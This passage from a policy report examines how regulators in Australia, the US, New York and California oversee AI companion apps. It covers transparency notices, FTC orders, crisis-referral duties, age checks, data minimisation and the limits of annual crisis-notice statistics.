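Users can download their chats and delete their accounts before the judge rules. Deleting now is safer than waiting, but users would also lose the character.

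## Rules on what operators must detect and report

Companies such as Luka, OpenAI and Character.AI have mostly decided for themselves what to look for in users' conversations and how much to tell outsiders. Governments have begun to limit that freedom. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have ordered companies to answer questions about their monitoring. California and New York require operators to respond when a user talks about suicide.

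### Australia's questions to four companion apps

On 16 October 2025 the Australian regulator eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, which are among the companion services most popular with Australian children. Each had to explain how it had met the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations between July and September that year. The questions covered age checks, safety staff, training data, and the software that checked what users typed and what the AI replied. eSafety published the answers company by company in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, but did not test whether they were true.

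| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Models on which it checked users' messages for self-harm | All | Some | Half | None |
| Models on which it checked the AI's replies for self-harm | All | All that it hosted itself | Some | None |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on app store ratings or on users' own statements about their age, and Chai took no action even when it found that a user was too young.

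The percentages of models checked may make the checking look better than it was, because an image model that few people use counts as much as the text model that handles most conversations. The half of Nomi's models that went unchecked included the one it had developed itself. eSafety also gives inconsistent figures for Nomi, reporting in one passage that it did not check replies for self-harm on 17% of its models and in another that it did not do so on 83%. Chai said it answered flagged messages with "resources and de-escalation for self-harm", which seems to contradict the "No" in the table, though it may have been describing a system it was still introducing.

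Nomi had no dedicated safety staff, which is less surprising given that it had only seven employees. Character.AI's 37 staff included 16 moderators. If it still had 16 a year later, when it had 12 million monthly users, it would have had one moderator for every 750,000 users.

Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm in those three months, while Chai confirmed 28 and Nomi two. A company with few rules can easily appear to have few problems. Chub, for example, had no figure to give because its terms of service did not mention self-harm, so users could not break a rule about it.

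eSafety also asked whether the companies used sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text is positive or negative, to notice when a conversation took a bad turn. None did. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said it used software that estimates what the user is trying to do. Its objection is reasonable, since a happy person may write a very sad story.

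Every company except Chub trained its models on users' conversations. A company that already uses private chats to improve its product has a weak argument that checking them for suicidal talk would invade users' privacy.

### What the companies did next

Chub blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, two weeks before the formal notice. Before the block, Australians who searched for some companions saw the message "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN". A VPN hides a user's location, so anyone who took this advice could probably keep using Chub after the block.

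Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026 and closed its chats to under-18s there. Chai stopped offering free access on 8 March 2026. Nomi told the regulator that it had improved its age assurance and its detection of self-harm material.

The notices were probably not the only reason the companies made these changes. Character.AI was already facing lawsuits in the United States, and it announced its ban on open-ended chat for teenagers less than two weeks after receiving its notice. Chai made its change the day before most of Australia's new codes on age-restricted material took effect. Companies that break the codes risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach, a stronger incentive than a list of questions. But eSafety learned from the answers where to look, and says it is using them to enforce the codes.

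### The FTC's orders to seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC asked how the companies tested and monitored their chatbots for harm before and after release, and how they enforced their age limits. It also asked how they made money from users' engagement and how they used or shared personal information from conversations. It makes sense to ask about safety and revenue together, because a company may use the same conversation to detect danger and to sell advertising. Character Technologies was the only company questioned whose main business was companions. The FTC did not include Luka, Chai, Nomi or Chub.

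Companies' answers in such studies usually stay confidential unless the FTC publishes a report. The FTC began its study of social media and video services in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, it would report on companion chatbots in 2029.

The FTC has since opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that it began in the summer of 2026 and concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. This investigation could lead to penalties, whereas the companion study is meant to gather information.

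### Which products the state laws cover

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot mainly by what it can do. Like the state's later toy ban, it uses much the same test of whether the chatbot is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines the product by its purpose, covering systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

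ChatGPT probably falls under California's law, because it can remember earlier conversations and some people use it as a friend. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. In New York, OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT rarely asks about emotions unprompted and is "primarily designed and marketed" for research and efficiency, which would exempt it. That argument gets weaker as OpenAI lets users choose how warm ChatGPT sounds.

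Australian data support California's approach. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 8% had ever used an AI companion, but 79% had used a companion or an assistant. Of that 79%, 54% had used one for what the regulator called companion-type purposes, which is about 43% of all the children. The category is broad, however, and includes asking for advice about physical health.

The laws are harder to apply to the text game AI Dungeon. California exempts a chatbot in a video game only if it sticks to the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex. AI Dungeon wouldn't qualify because its players can type anything. A court would still have to decide whether the game can meet a player's social needs, and someone who has returned to the same character for months might well say that it does. New York has no exemption for games, but Latitude could argue that it designed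 AI Dungeon to continue stories rather than to simulate a relationship.

Bondu's talking toy, built to keep up a friendship with a child, clearly fits California's definition of a companion chatbot in SB 243. California exempts voice assistants only if they do not sustain a relationship. The toy probably also falls under New York's law if it asks about children's feelings unprompted. SB 243 still matters for toys sold before California's ban.

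New York has since widened its rules for children. A law signed on 28 October 2026 bans operators from offering any of twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature to minors or to users whose age they haven't checked. *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the law's definition, which includes any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" in ordinary language. A research or productivity tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics. The law would seem to cover ChatGPT, AI Dungeon and Bondu. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

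### Crisis protocols, reminders and lawsuits

California's SB 243 bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless they have a protocol to stop it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect such thoughts, as well as to refer users. In practice California requires detection too, because operators can't refer these users without first identifying them. The law firm ZwillGen thinks operators may need to monitor both users' messages and the chatbot's replies in real time.

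The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires operators to remind every user that they are not talking to a human. It requires the reminder at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. California's original law required reminders every three hours only for users the operator knew were minors. Someone who spent two hours a day on Character.AI, the average for its users, would never have seen a three-hour reminder. Reminders may prevent confusion but, as with ELIZA, probably won't end many attachments.

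In California, a person injured by a breach of SB 243 can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the companion law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. An attorney general can act before anyone gets hurt, but injured users in New York depend on that office to enforce the law.

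### California's second law

In January 2026 Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, proposed amending it to require operators to prevent sexual content for known minors, instead of only taking "reasonable measures" to do so. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that industry groups replied that nobody had yet had a chance to see how the original law worked.

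In September California enacted a much broader law, SB 1119, which deletes the disputed passage. Operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the main protections meant for children. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't use earlier conversations in later ones. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children or claiming to be conscious. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

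SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and removes the old duties towards known minors, but most of the new duties start on 1 July. For the six months in between, California law will apparently not require even the three-hourly reminder.

From July, an operator must act when it determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm. According to the law as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it can either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher writes that the operator will have to alert the parents, which leaves out the second option. The operator must not alert the parent if that could put the child in serious danger. Hello Barbie raised the same problem, and an operator will often have no way of knowing which parents are dangerous.

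An operator that alerts a parent in such a case must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and can't delete the child's account during that time. The same applies if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of their conversations with the chatbot. Bereaved parents may need these records to find out what happened, and a company facing a lawsuit might otherwise have a reason to delete them. But the company will also be storing very painful things that a child wrote.

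An operator that connects a child to a crisis line without alerting a parent seems to have no duty to keep the conversation unless it learns of serious harm. A company might therefore choose the crisis line to protect privacy or to avoid holding evidence against itself.

### Detecting suicidal talk without keeping it

A duty to detect suicidal talk can be compatible with data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect and keep no more personal information than it needs. Software has to check every message to find the few that contain suicidal talk, but it can do this without a person reading them, and the operator doesn't have to store the results or link them to names.

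An operator can count the users who say they want to die without keeping a record of who they are. The chatbot already has to process each message to answer it, and a classifier can score the message for suicide risk at the same time. If the score is high enough, the app shows the user a helpline number, and the operator adds one to the day's total and discards the score. Someone who hacked the system the next day would find no list of suicidal users. Latitude could do this without breaking its promise not to read AI Dungeon's private stories.

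Operators that keep so few records may miss a user whose messages get darker over several weeks if no single message is alarming enough to trigger a notice. An app could reduce this problem by keeping a running score on the user's own phone and deleting it after a few weeks, which wouldn't give the company another sensitive record.

Companies also need examples to test their classifiers, and some do very little testing. When eSafety asked for error rates, Chub had none, Nomi no longer recorded them, and Chai gave only "high, medium or low". Clinicians could write test conversations, or users could donate real ones, as some of Character.AI's users did for the Stanford-led study. People would still have to read the donated conversations, but with the donors' consent.

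The right to sue may encourage operators to keep more data than they need. An operator accused of failing to show a crisis notice will want proof that it did, and the easiest way to have that proof is to save everything. It could instead record only that a notice appeared on a particular account, and the date. Even that record suggests that the person wrote about suicide, so the operator should delete it as soon as it is no longer needed for a possible claim.

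Human review is easier to justify before an operator calls a parent or the police than before it shows a helpline number, because a mistaken call does far more harm. The suicide provisions in these laws do not require operators to call the police.

Age checks raise the same issue, because an operator can't treat children differently without learning something about everyone's age. Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika partly because Luka did not check ages, so even a privacy regulator may want a company to find out more about its users. To limit the loss of privacy, New York's new law requires providers to delete age data after checking it and to offer a method that doesn't depend on government identification, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

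### What a count of crisis notices can show

From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The reports may not include personal information about users, and the office will publish data from them.

The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but does not specify any, as Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out. Two companies could therefore use very different classifiers and still report similar totals. In an invented example, each company has 10 million users, 20,000 of them in danger, and nobody receives more than one notice. Company A's classifier catches 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Company B's catches 40% and wrongly flags 0.2%. Each company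 would report about 28,000 notices.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger who see a notice | 18,000 | 8,000 |
| Other people who see a notice | 9,980 | 19,960 |
| Notices reported to the state | 27,980 | 27,960 |
| People in danger who see nothing | 2,000 | 12,000 |

Both companies would report almost the same number to the state, although B misses six times as many people in danger. Real totals will be even harder to interpret, because one person may receive thirty notices in a bad month. A rising total could mean that more users are in distress, that the company has more users, or that it has made its classifier more sensitive.

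SB 243 makes this worse by limiting the annual report to the items it lists. The report can't include how many users an operator has or how many different people received a notice, although neither figure would identify anybody. The legislature could fix this by asking for both figures, along with the results of tests on conversations whose correct classification is known.

A very low count can still show that a protocol barely works. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week are suicidal. If it reported only a few hundred notices for a year, something would be badly wrong, even if it had counted only Californians.

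Independent audits could reveal much more, because auditors can examine how a company tested its protections. SB 1119 requires a first audit of existing chatbots by 1 January 2029 and another every two years after that, but the public will see only a high-level summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption almost certainly covers Nomi, which told eSafety it had seven employees and nobody dedicated to safety.
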